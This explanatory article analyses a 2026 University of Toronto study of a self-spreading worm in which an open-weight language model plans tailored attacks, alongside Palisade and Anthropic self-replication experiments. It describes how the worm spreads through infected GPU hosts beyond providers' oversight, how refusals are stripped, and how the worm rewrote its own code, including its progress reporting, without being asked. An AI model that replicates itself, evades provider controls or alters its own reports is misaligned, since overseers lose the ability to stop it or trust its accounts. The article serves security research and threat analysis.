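# The University of Toronto's self-spreading AI worm of June 2026

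## What was announced in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, a team led by Nicolas Papernot, an associate professor of computer engineering at the University of Toronto, published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a computer worm that plans its own attacks. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without a person having to open or click anything. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks. The Toronto prototype, an *adaptive* worm, used a freely downloadable AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine it reached. The team released it 15 times, for seven days each, on a sealed test network of 33 hosts (a host is any machine on a network, such as a server, laptop, printer or camera), and nobody steered it after launch. On average, it took administrator-level control of 23.1 hosts and started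 working copies of itself on 20.4.

Debate about AI and hacking that spring had centred on the most powerful commercial models. In April the AI company Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos model to about 40 organisations because hackers could use it to exploit security holes faster, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report on the Toronto paper. Small free models drew less concern, since many experts assumed they were too weak to drive a worm. On a web page with the same title as the paper, Guan and colleagues say they set out to test that assumption. Their prototype exploits publicly known flaws and mistakes people make when setting up their machines. Unlike Mythos, it does not find previously unknown flaws.

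### The authors and their funders

Six people wrote the paper. Jonas Guan, Tom Blanchard, Hengrui Jia and Papernot belong to both the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Hanna Foerster is at the University of Cambridge, and Gabriel Huang works for ServiceNow, a business-software company.

Guan led the research team and built the test network and its containment. Blanchard and Jia wrote the first version of the agent, the part of the worm that chooses actions and carries them out. Blanchard also led the data analysis. Foerster developed the system that selects the information given to the AI model at each point. Huang designed the framework that divides an attack into stages. Papernot started and supervised the project, dealt with government bodies before publication and wrote the ethics statement.

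Funding for the project came from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and an Alliance grant from NSERC, Canada's federal research council for science and engineering. The partners in that grant were ServiceNow, which also employed one of the paper's authors, and Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency. Papernot also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research post at the Vector Institute. Guan and colleagues say in their funding statement that researchers on such grants do not speak for the defence agency or the Canadian government.

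### Worms, viruses and WannaCry

In computer security, "virus" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech, where it covers almost any malicious software. The glossary entry *virus* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines a virus as code that inserts a copy of itself into another program and cannot run until someone runs that program. A virus in an email attachment, for example, can't run until someone opens the attachment. IEEE's *Worm* describes a worm as a complete program that spreads across networks by itself, through weaknesses in the systems it reaches, so it needs neither a host program nor a person to open it.

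A worm spreads independently only after it is launched. TechTarget, in *computer worm*, cites a 1996 definition from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, under which worms spread without human intervention "after they are started". Papernot likewise told the news agency AFP in an October interview that a person has to launch his prototype agent before it can replicate. eNCA published the interview as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026).

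A worm needs a weakness, called a vulnerability, to get into a host. It may be a software flaw or a bad setting, such as a reused password. WannaCry, the best-known worm of the past decade, depended on a single software flaw. It was also ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment. From each infected computer, WannaCry searched the network for others that answered requests through an old version of the Windows file-sharing service, then used the flaw in that service to install itself on them. The attack began on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's National Health Service.

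A worm of this kind can't infect a computer once a patch, a software update that removes a known flaw, has fixed the flaw it uses. WannaCry could still find a patched machine and send it requests, but it had no second method to try. As more owners install the patch, each infected computer finds fewer victims, until the spread dies out. Some worms carried several attacks, as Guan and colleagues point out, but the list was still finite and defenders could block them one by one.

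A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told the National Audit Office that all the organisations infected by WannaCry shared the same vulnerability. NHS Digital had told them to patch in alerts sent in March and April 2017. Most of the infected NHS devices ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, but their owners had not applied the update. A kill-switch, rather than patching, ended the emergency of 12 May. A security researcher activated it that evening, after which WannaCry stopped locking devices.

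If defenders close one route into a host, an adaptive worm can look for another, so they have no fixed list of routes to close. The new route does not have to be a software flaw. In the eNCA interview, Papernot gave the examples of a password used for several services and a badly configured database.

### The model, the harness and the chip

The prototype's AI is a large language model, a program that produces text, including computer code and commands. Such a model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, billions of numbers fixed during training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company can refuse a request or close an account.

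An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer cannot monitor how these copies are used or recall them. The University of Toronto's announcement of 2 June, *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*, explains that users with enough technical knowledge can also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model published in 2025, did not train it further, and did not name it in the paper.

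A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a network, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. The harness sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model chooses, records the result and prompts it for the next step. Guan and colleagues attribute much of their result to the harness. Small models lose track of long tasks, repeat failed attempts and write faulty code. The harness limited the model to one narrow task at a time and supplied facts it lacked.

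Language models usually run on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. The practical limit is memory, because a model runs well only if its weights fit in the GPU's memory. The Toronto model fitted on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### The press coverage and its errors

The New York Times published its story on 2 June, the day the paper came out. Scientific American followed on 3 June with *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*, which credited the Times with the first report. The only expert it quoted was David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who took no part in the study but is thanked in the paper for feedback on the manuscript. For Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm*, also published on 3 June, Goldman (2026) interviewed three security specialists from outside the university, who disagreed with one another.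 Gizmodo published *‘A Fundamentally New Threat’* that week, and its full headline adds that the worm "might be unstoppable". Live Science published *'You can't patch your way out of it'* on 25 June.

Live Science names "cybersecurity firm CleverHans" as a co-developer, but CleverHans is Papernot's research group at the university and the Vector Institute. ServiceNow is the only company that employs any of the paper's authors.

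The same article defines an open-weight model as one "for which training data is publicly available", but the term means that the weights are public. A developer can release the weights and keep the training data secret, so a person who downloads the model may have no way of knowing what text it was trained on. Gizmodo is similarly imprecise when it calls the model "open source", a term that many people reserve for releases that include much more than the weights. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Нова тактика кібератак* (2026), reported on 6 June that the researchers had reworked the model for harder tasks, but the researchers left the model unchanged and worked on the harness. The model also did not "learn" in the technical sense, despite the headline in Scientific American, because its weights stayed the same throughout. The harness accumulated notes and stolen passwords, which the copies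 of the worm shared.

Hardware matters more for judging the threat. An ordinary laptop or office PC does not have a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, although Live Science says the model can run "offline on normal computers". The team used 30 GPUs: ten A100s and 20 RTX PRO 6000 cards with 96 gigabytes each. The RTX cards are made for workstations, so a suitable GPU need not be in a data centre. Such GPUs are specialist equipment, but they are not rare. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with enough memory. The New York Times story, reprinted by The Star, correctly reports that the worm has to find a powerful machine to run on and can then attack weaker ones, such as laptops, printers and cameras.

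This limit applies to the June prototype and may not last. In October Anthropic warned that AI worms could soon spread through smart-home devices. Papernot told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, that the new part of that work was Anthropic showing how to split a model across several cheap devices, such as smart TV boxes, so that no single powerful machine is needed.

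Several accounts also overstate the results. Goldman wrote that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines. The paper gives the figure as 73.8%, but 23.1 hosts out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified. She also credited the worm with "a permanent presence" on its victims, although the team deliberately left out the features that malware uses to survive removal. The University of Toronto claimed in its own announcement that such a worm "can seize control of an entire network", but the average run did not achieve this. The printers and cameras in the test were virtual machines on the team's servers, not physical devices.

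Some of the coverage also got the history wrong. Goldman lists Heartbleed, from 2014, among famous worms, but Heartbleed was a software flaw and did not spread by itself. Gizmodo says WannaCry's flaw was "promptly patched up" after the outbreak, but the patch had existed for months before the worm struck. The order matters for the Toronto result because the prototype also exploits known weaknesses that people have left unfixed.

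Specialists who understood the facts still disagreed about the result. Gary McGraw, head of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, an AI-security nonprofit, told Goldman that it was "bigger than Mythos". Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing firm Dvuln, called it "an important warning sign rather than a surprise". They and other readers of the paper differed over whether patching can stop an adaptive worm, whether one would survive on a defended network, how new the idea is and how much harm it could do.

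## How the prototype spread

The Toronto worm repeatedly found a host, looked for a weakness, gained control and installed a copy of itself. It then moved on to another host, while the copy began the same cycle from the newly infected one. WannaCry followed much the same stages, but its developers had worked out the difficult ones in advance.

### From the first search to a new copy

Guan and colleagues gave the worm no map of the test network and no list of its operating systems or weaknesses. They placed one copy on a machine, as if an attacker had already broken into it. From there the worm searched for hosts it could reach, picked one and collected information about the software running on it.

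Many hosts had a published software flaw, which the worm found by identifying the version of a program on the host and checking it against a public catalogue of flaws. Other hosts had setup mistakes, such as an unchanged default password. No catalogue records which machines have such mistakes, so the worm had to guess from several clues and test its guess.

Gaining control of a machine often took two steps. A first break-in may give an attacker only the rights of an ordinary user, who cannot change the whole system. In that case, the worm looked for a second weakness, inside the machine, that would give it administrator rights. A worm can often copy itself without those rights, but the team required them in its tests because gaining them showed that the worm could complete an attack of several steps.

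Once it controlled a host, the worm installed a copy of itself there and started it. The team had set up several hosts so that the way in was a shared password found elsewhere on the network. Guan and colleagues count the first agent's copies as the first generation, the copies those make as the second, and so on. The longest chains reached seven generations.

Many of the worm's attacks failed. Even when it had correctly identified a host's weakness, fewer than half of its attempts ended in control of the host. When the worm made no progress, it gave up, and the same copy or another one usually tried again later. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a later attempt could take a different approach. These repeated attempts account for much of the spread.

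The method was also slow, because the harness had to query the model hundreds of times for each host, whereas a conventional worm replays an attack its author has already written.

### What the model decided

The worm used a large language model to interpret what it had found, propose a way into a system, choose the next action and change the plan when something failed. The model also wrote the commands and short programs that an attack required, adapting published attack code where it existed.

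The harness handled the rest, and it checked that one stage had succeeded before the model could start on the next.

The model kept making errors when it had to install new copies of the worm by itself, because operating systems differ in their installed software and permissions. The team therefore wrote programs for the standard steps and left the model to handle exceptions, such as a missing component or a refused permission. With these programs, the worm started a working copy on most of the hosts it controlled.

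Security testers have long used programs that run through large collections of known attacks without AI, and a worm could carry such a collection. But such a program follows checks and branches that its author wrote beforehand. Guan and colleagues argue that it generally cannot interpret ambiguous evidence or put together a new sequence of steps from what it observes, and they gave these tasks to the model. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, similarly told Live Science that the intelligence lay in how quickly the worm could choose and order attacks on known weaknesses.

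### Why small models had seemed too weak

Models small enough to run on one GPU have weaknesses that gave good reason to doubt they could do this work. They repeat failed attempts and take steps in the wrong order, for example by trying to gain administrator rights on a machine they have not yet entered. They can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so they may lose track of a password before it becomes useful. They know less than large models about specialised attack techniques, and they confuse one open connection with another. They also make coding errors, and a single misplaced quotation mark can make an attack fail.

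Earlier tests supported the doubts. Xiaoyang Chen and colleagues assessed 17 models in 2025 and found that none could complete a full attack against up-to-date defences. Guan and colleagues reply that such evaluations have often underestimated models by using simple harnesses and isolated puzzles.

Guan and colleagues' explanation separates a model's knowledge from its reasoning ability. A small model may correctly identify a flaw in a website and still fail to exploit it because it lacks the exact form of the command. The harness can supply the missing details when needed. They present this as a hypothesis, and one of their results supports it. The worm took control of hosts whose flaws became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. For two of the three flaws, however, the harness supplied published attack instructions. The model had to apply them to a particular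 machine, which is easier than devising an attack from a bare description of a flaw.

The harness compensated less well for poor coding. Faulty attack code remained the most common reason the worm failed after identifying a weakness.

Guan and colleagues side with a growing view in the field that harness design now limits what AI can do in attacks more than model ability does. An experiment published less than a month earlier by Palisade Research, an AI-safety organisation, suggests that both matter. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave several models a general-purpose coding harness and told them to break into a server and copy themselves onto it. An open-weight model running on a single A100 succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, excluding those in which it refused. A small model could therefore copy itself without a harness as elaborate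 as Toronto's, although the target had one easy weakness and no defences.

In the same experiment, one model with 35 billion parameters gained full control of the server in 36% of its runs. Its successor, with the same number of parameters and the same harness, did so in 81%. An attacker could therefore make the worm more capable by swapping in a newer model, without redesigning the software around it.

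### Two tiers of infected machines

Even a small model needs more memory than a printer or camera has, so the worm installs the model together with the agent only on hosts with a suitable GPU. On a weaker device it installs only the agent, which sends prompts across the network to an infected GPU host and acts on the model's output.

Under this design, an infected camera gives the worm another place to attack from but adds no computing power for the model, which runs elsewhere. The camera only sends queries to it, so Tom Vazdar of the Open Institute of Technology overstated the camera's part when he told Live Science that it "becomes a thinking node in the attack network".

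The design also has no single server or account that defenders can shut down to stop the worm. Any infected GPU host can process requests from the others. If one goes offline, the agents use another, and the surviving copies can reinfect machines that their owners have cleaned. By contrast, much conventional malware takes orders from a server run by the attackers, and investigators can disable it by shutting that server down. If an attacker relies on a commercial AI model, the company can close the account.

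Agents on weaker devices cannot run the model themselves, so if defenders found and removed every infected GPU host, the remaining copies of the worm could not plan an attack. Only five of the 33 hosts on the test network were set up as GPU machines. Guan and colleagues' conclusion that disabling "any subset" of the infected hosts would not stop the worm is therefore too strong. A more careful claim would be that once the worm controls two or more GPU hosts, losing any one of them does not stop it.

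The 15 main runs did not test even that claim. The team wanted to carry out all 15 at once and had 30 GPUs, so it kept the model on a shared pool of machines outside the test network. Each copy of the worm sent its requests back along the chain of infected hosts to the first one, which forwarded them to the pool. These runs therefore relied on a central machine, and switching off the first host would have cut every copy off from the model. The pool could handle about ten requests at a time for each run, which the team compares to the capacity of a worm that has already captured a few GPU hosts.

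The main runs left out setting up the model on a GPU host, so the team tested that step in a separate experiment. They gave the worm administrator access to the five GPU hosts, this time with real GPUs attached. In 22 of 32 attempts, the worm set up the model there and started a copy of itself that used it. The worm can therefore add to its own computing power, at least when it already controls the machine. The experiment did not examine what happens when a spreading worm loses a GPU host that other copies depend on.

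Air and colleagues used a simpler arrangement, in which every copy included the whole model. In one demonstration, a model spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes. Each copy could work without the others, but every server on the route needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The Toronto worm can occupy far more kinds of machine, but most of its copies depend on a few powerful hosts.

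### What "autonomous" means here

The Toronto worm was autonomous in that nobody intervened after the launch, but people had already made the important choices. Papernot's team set the goal of taking control of as many hosts as possible, built the harness, wrote guidance for the unmodified model and started one agent on one machine.

Building such a worm still takes technical expertise, as the University of Toronto acknowledges in its announcement. An attacker saves effort later, because the worm needs no operator while it spreads. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an AI agent carried out 80–90% of the work, but people still stepped in at four to six decision points. The Toronto worm selected its own targets, gave up on some of them and launched new copies, all without human intervention.

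Air and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability to copy itself from its propensity, meaning whether it seeks to do so. The Toronto tests measured capability, since the model was working towards a goal that people had given it. They are not evidence that the model would try to spread if left to itself. The worm departed from its instructions in one respect, altering its own code several times during the tests without being told to.

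## What the fifteen test runs found

Most of the worm's individual attacks failed, but in an average week it took control of 70% of the network. Both results depend heavily on the network that Papernot's team built for the test.

### The test network

Guan and colleagues named their simulated company FakeCorp. Twenty of its 33 hosts were Linux servers and workstations, and four ran versions of Windows Server released between 2008 and 2022. Another four simulated connected devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. The remaining five were Linux machines the team designated as GPU hosts. The worm started from an attacker-controlled machine that was not one of the 33.

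The team planted at least one weakness in every host, choosing from three public references that security staff use. The network contained 11 flaws from the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, including the Windows flaw behind WannaCry and the one that let intruders into the credit-reporting company Equifax in 2017. The other two references cover common weaknesses in web applications and the methods intruders use once inside a network. The team took setup mistakes from these, such as a default password or a control interface that requires no login.

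On 22 of the hosts, the planned route used one weakness to get in and another to gain administrator rights. The team gave the worm a working login on two of these, so there it only had to gain administrator rights. On five other hosts, the planned way in was a password that the worm first had to find on a different machine.

The results come from an undefended network. Its hosts had no endpoint detection (security software on each machine that detects and blocks suspicious behaviour), no antivirus and no active firewall, and every host could reach every other. A real company would have many machines without an exploitable weakness, and Guan and colleagues call the density of weak hosts in their network "artificial".

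In ten of the 15 runs, a setup error made one of the GPU hosts impossible to break into, so the worm could control at most 32 hosts.

All 15 runs used the same model and the same set of hosts, so the differences between runs come from random variation in what the worm did. These differences don't show how much the result would vary from one company's network to another.

The worm could rewrite its own code, including the part that reported its progress, so the team did not rely on those reports alone. After each run, a script logged in to every machine with the researchers' passwords and looked for running copies of the worm and traces of copies that had stopped. A separate check tested whether the worm had administrator rights. The published figures for control and copying include only the machines where the worm's reports and the checks agreed.

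### Averages per run

After seven days, the worm had on average correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 hosts, taken control of 23.1 and started a working copy on 20.4. The longest chain of copies in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached seven. In the run that Guan and colleagues present as representative, the worm took control of 27 hosts, more than average, over five generations.

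The paper reports controlled hosts as 73.8% of the 31.3, but copies as 61.8% of all 33 hosts. Comparing the two percentages therefore overstates how many controlled hosts failed to receive a copy. The Hacker News, a security news site, came closer than other outlets when it described the 23.1 as "roughly three-quarters of the hosts it actively targeted". That description is still slightly inaccurate, because the worm also attacked hosts whose weakness it had misidentified.

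The worm needed about five days to reach half the network. The number of infected hosts rose at a steady rate at first and then more slowly. Growth would have sped up if each copy had found new victims at a constant rate.

The difference probably has two causes. All the copies in a run shared access to the model, which was limited to about ten requests at a time, so a twentieth copy gave the worm another place to attack from but no more capacity to plan. The worm also compromised the easy hosts early, which left the copies working on hosts where most attacks failed.

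The team excluded one further run from the results. In that run the worm spread much faster because the researchers had accidentally packed a file of administrator passwords for the whole network with its code. The worm found the passwords, and its copies shared them. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. The team was right to leave this run out of the averages, since the worm didn't have to break in. On a real network, a worm that found a store of administrator passwords could speed up in the same way.

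### From 954 attempts to 306 copies

Guan and colleagues define an attempt as one copy of the worm working on one host. The 15 runs produced 954 attempts, about 64 per run, or roughly two for each host.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack begun | 954 | – | 100% |
| Correct weakness identified | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Administrator control gained | 346 | 44% | 36% |
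| Working copy started | 306 | 88% | 32% |

The paper reports the 44% as a success rate "over all attempts", but that figure is 346 out of 785, which excludes attempts that never found the right weakness. When those attempts are included, 36% gained control and 32% produced a copy.

The worm skips hosts it already controls, so each success in a run is a different host. Dividing the totals of 346 and 306 by 15 gives 23.1 and 20.4, which match the averages per run.

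Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. A separate list of results for each host adds up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, a rate of 34% instead of 36%. The discrepancy is too small to change any conclusion here, but it makes differences of one or two percentage points in the paper's results meaningless.

The worm did not identify the right weakness in 169 attempts. Most commonly, in 76 of them, the model guessed at standard web application flaws and missed the actual one. In another 54, it found the right program but did not examine it closely enough.

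In a further 439 attempts, the model identified the weakness but did not gain control. In 288 of these, the attack was faulty because the model had made an error in the code, set up a tool wrongly or failed to carry the result of one step into the next. In 108, the model had identified the type of flaw but could not find the part of the system that contained it. In about 20, it got into a host but failed to gain administrator rights.

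Faulty attacks account for 66% of the failures at this one stage and 44% of the 648 attempts that ended without a copy. Guan and colleagues describe the 66% as a share of all failures.

The evidence for these reasons is weaker than the evidence for control and copying. The researchers confirmed the 346 and the 306 by inspecting the machines, but they relied on another language model's labels for the 785 and the breakdown of failures. That model judged whether the worm had described each weakness correctly and why each failed attempt had failed. A simple text comparison could not check the descriptions because the worm wrote them in its own words.

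If the labels are broadly correct, the worm usually chose a sensible attack and then carried it out badly. Guan and colleagues conclude that success rates will rise as small models get better at writing code. The Palisade experiment supports this conclusion, since a newer model of the same size more than doubled its predecessor's success rate with the same harness.

### Easy and hard hosts

Guan and colleagues also grouped the hosts by the kind of attack they required. For this comparison, they calculated each host's success rate and then averaged the rates, so that the hardest hosts, which received the most attempts, would not dominate the figures.

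| Kind of attack | Hosts | Weakness identified | Control gained once identified | Control gained overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining administrator rights on a Linux machine | 4 | 94.1% | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| Attacking a network service | 10 | 87.1% | 63.1% | 55.2% |
| Attacking a web application | 14 | 73.5% | 48.5% | 39.1% |
| Using a password found elsewhere | 2 | 81.2% | 34.4% | 27.9% |
| Gaining administrator rights on a Windows machine | 3 | 76.5% | 33.7% | 24.8% |

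The worm did best against Linux machines and their services, which behave in well-documented ways and make up most of the exercises that developers use to test AI hacking agents. On Windows it had to use typed commands, while most of a model's training text about running Windows describes menus and buttons. Attacks with a found password depended on whether any copy of the worm had already found the right one. The password figures come from only two hosts and the Windows figures from only three, so their order at the bottom of the table means little.

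Success rates for individual web applications varied widely around the average. The worm took over one web host at the first attempt in every run, but it took over the host with the Equifax flaw only once in 54 attempts. It also had trouble with the WannaCry flaw, taking over the host that had it in eight of the 15 runs, with 30 attempts in total. Attackers with working code have used both flaws to do great damage, but the small model could not exploit them reliably.

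The worm handled setup mistakes at least as well as published software flaws. It identified 82.6% of the mistakes and 80.3% of the flaws, and after identifying them it gained control 55% and 52% of the time, respectively. This matters for the claim that the worm adapts, because it could not look up the mistakes in a catalogue.

Success rates were also similar, at 53% on hosts where the worm could use a standard collection of ready-made attacks and 54% on hosts where it could not. This suggests that the worm did not depend on the collection. But the two groups contained different hosts, so the comparison is weaker than testing the same hosts with and without the collection.

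The worm gained control of fifteen of the hosts in at least 13 of the 15 runs each. It gained control of six others in five runs or fewer each, not counting the GPU host with the setup error. The worm made 310 of its 996 listed attempts on those six and gained control 19 times.

### What retries could and could not do

Most of the worm's attempts to copy itself failed, but repeated attempts allowed it to take over most of the network. If each attempt had a 32% chance of producing a copy, the average over all 954, and attempts did not affect one another, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.68³, or about 31%. At least one of the three would succeed about 69% of the time.

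The calculation is correct only if all hosts are equally difficult, and they were not. Suppose two hosts have success rates of 60% and 4%, which also average 32%. After three attempts, the worm has a 94% chance of copying itself to the first but only a 12% chance with the second. The average is 53%, well below the calculated 69%, because extra attempts are wasted on a host the worm would have infected anyway and help little on one where it nearly always fails.

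The worm attacked the host with the Equifax flaw 3.6 times per run on average, but gained control of it in only one of the 15 runs. If each attempt had had the overall 36% chance of gaining control, the worm would have taken the host in about 12 runs.

Retries made the most difference on moderately difficult hosts. For example, the worm gained control of one Linux server in only nine of 44 attempts, but because it kept trying, it held that server by the end of nine of the 15 runs.

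Attempts on the same host also affected one another. A password that one copy found could open a host that an earlier copy had failed to break into. But the analysis attributes three failures to a service that had stopped working properly, probably because of a previous attack. All the copies ran the same model, so they were likely to make some of the same mistakes. Nobody was watching for failed attacks in the test, and a failure only delayed the worm.

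### Flaws newer than the model

Three of the 33 hosts had flaws published after the model's training ended. These were one-day vulnerabilities, meaning that their details were public but many machines were not yet patched. One flaw was in Marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. The other two, known as Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, were in the core of Linux and let an ordinary user gain administrator rights.

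The worm gained control in 41 of 67 attempts on these three hosts, or 61%. Guan and colleagues report 13 successes in 27 attempts on the Marimo host, 13 in 23 on the Copy Fail host and 15 in 17 on the Dirty Frag host. All three were among the easier targets on the network, and the worm took control of each in at least 13 of the 15 runs.

Because the test network had no internet connection, the harness searched a local collection of documents about known flaws and passed the relevant text to the model. For the two Linux flaws, a single document with published attack instructions was enough.

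The Hacker News accurately describes this as "ingesting public advisory text at runtime", though readers could think the worm found the advisories on the internet by itself. The experiment showed that the worm could use new information without retraining or software changes, but did not test whether it could find that information, judge its reliability and add it to the collection unaided.

The flaws also partly explain the high success rate. The published attack code for Dirty Frag is unusually reliable, working almost every time. On the Dirty Frag and Copy Fail hosts, the worm still had to find a password to get in before it could follow the instructions.

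Guan and colleagues also say the worm can take in newly published flaws "within hours of disclosure", but their runs did not measure how soon it could use them. The Marimo flaw became public on 8 April and Copy Fail on 29 April, and they describe the flaws as a few weeks old. The runs show that the worm can attack a host after a flaw is published and before the host is patched.

### Installing the model on captured GPUs

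Because the main runs used the shared pool of GPUs, the worm never had to set up the model on a captured machine. When the worm took over one of the five designated GPU hosts, it started extra copies there, which simulated gaining computing power.

The team tested model installation separately, making eight attempts on each of three GPU hosts and four on each of the other two. The worm installed the model in 22 of the 32 attempts, or 68.8%. In 30 attempts it at least started an ordinary copy of itself, which could send its requests to the shared pool if the local model did not work.

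Guan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the extra software a model needs. The worm had to install, configure and start this software, and check that other copies could connect. The researchers expect a better-prepared harness would remove much of the problem.

Combining this test with the main runs roughly indicates how much computing power the worm might capture. When all five GPU hosts were set up correctly, the worm's success rates on each imply that it would control about 4.3 of them by the end of a week. If it could install the model on 68.8% of those, it would have about three working GPU hosts. The estimate assumes that the worm would make only one installation attempt on each host and would spread as fast as it did with the shared pool.

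From the first hour, the pool let the worm run about ten requests at once. That is roughly the capacity of two or three captured machines, since one of the team's GPUs could handle between three and six requests at once, depending on the type. Guan and colleagues justify this head start by supposing that the worm has already infected GPU hosts on another network. They accept that the worm might spread more slowly than in their tests if an attacker began with a single GPU, because it would have less capacity until it captured more.

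The researchers also argue that the shared pool did not inflate the number of hosts the worm reached, because a copy that fails to install the model can use one already running elsewhere. That would be true if the worm had unlimited time, but each run stopped after seven days. A worm that had to wait longer for its model would have made fewer attempts in that time and probably controlled fewer hosts.

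## The case that this is a new kind of threat

Until now, an attacker could adapt an attack to each target or reach a great many targets, but not both. According to Guan and colleagues, an adaptive worm can do both, and they argue that this changes who is worth attacking.

### Many targets, each with its own attack

A skilled intruder takes time to study a network, notice what its owners have overlooked and plan an attack around it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 hosts. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. At that rate, attacking a thousand such networks would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Attackers therefore save this effort for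 victims with something valuable to take.

Conventional worms have the opposite limits. WannaCry spread around the world, but by a single route.

An adaptive worm uses a language model to do an expert's work on each host, and it reaches more machines by copying itself. A criminal has reason to attack when the likely gain exceeds the cost of trying. If trying costs almost nothing, a small firm's neglected server becomes worth attacking, even when the chance of success is low. A machine with no valuable data can still serve as a base for the next attack. For these reasons, Guan and colleagues call every machine connected to the internet a potential target. They add that a state could in principle program such a worm to keep long-term access to chosen victims in many places at once.

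Citing reports from the OECD and the RAND Corporation, Guan and colleagues say most real attacks exploit published flaws, unpatched systems and setup mistakes. A worm therefore needs a model only good enough to turn that public knowledge into a working attack on a particular machine, not one that can discover unknown flaws.

The Toronto tests support the claim about tailoring better than the claim about scale. The worm worked out attacks on Linux servers, Windows servers and simulated devices, which had little in common. But the network had only 33 hosts, and the worm's spread slowed over the week.

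### What the next infection costs

Guan and colleagues say the worm spreads at "zero marginal cost", meaning that each additional infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims supply the hardware and pay for the electricity.

The Toronto design is new in that it lets an attacker tailor attacks for free, using computing power taken from the victims. Tailoring used to require experts or, more recently, a paid account with an AI company. Spreading for free is older, since WannaCry also ran on its victims' machines.

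Building the worm's harness took Papernot's team specialist knowledge of both AI and hacking, so the word "cheap" in Live Science's headline is fair only for running the worm. Such tools may become easier to build. Jamieson O'Reilly of Dvuln told Goldman that AI is steadily reducing the expertise they require.

The attacker also needs a first GPU. Guan and colleagues cite prices of $25,000 to $40,000 for recent data-centre models, although an attacker could rent one or break into a machine that has one. This is a one-off expense, so a $40,000 GPU works out at $2,000 per host if the worm infects 20 hosts and $2 per host if it infects 20,000.

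Nor does "free" mean unlimited, since only captured GPUs add to the worm's capacity to plan.

The main runs did not test the zero-cost claim, because the model ran on the researchers' own GPUs. In the separate GPU test, the worm started with administrator access. No experiment ran the whole cycle, in which the worm breaks in, copies itself and then uses the GPUs it has just stolen to plan its next attacks. Guan and colleagues call this cycle a "self-sustaining process" and their core finding, but they demonstrated its parts separately.

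Stolen hardware may also save an attacker less money than the argument implies, because paying for a model is already cheap. AISI estimates that a long run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. The same usage cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese and open-weight. Neither open-weight model completed the attack, so these are prices for attempts, not successful break-ins. Still, a thousand attempts with DeepSeek's model would cost about $1,200. The greater advantage of stolen hardware is that no supplier can notice the activity and cut it off.

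Guan and colleagues expect the supply of usable hardware to grow as consumer devices become able to run language models. Anthropic's October study gives an idea of how far off that is. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 networked Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes 21 minutes, and 300 such answers take more than four days. The Toronto worm needs hundreds of answers for each host, so a worm running at this speed would spend most of a week on each machine.

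Anthropic also tested whether a model could spread between devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. But the researchers had left the devices without a login, and they describe the result as an upper bound. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

### Why AI companies could not switch it off

Companies that run AI models on their own servers try to stop misuse by training the models to refuse harmful requests, limiting how many requests a customer can send, scanning traffic for signs of an attack and closing offenders' accounts. All but the first of these depend on requests passing through the company's servers. The Toronto worm's requests are designed to travel only between infected machines, so the model's developer never sees them and has no account to close.

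A model can still refuse requests after someone downloads it, but AISI points out that these refusals are often easy to remove. In government tests, refusals did little to limit recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but this barely affected AISI's results.

To make the point clearly, Guan and colleagues barred the worm from using commercial AI accounts or rented cloud computers it might have found on its victims' machines. They conclude that the companies' controls, even if perfect, would be "structurally irrelevant" to stopping its spread.

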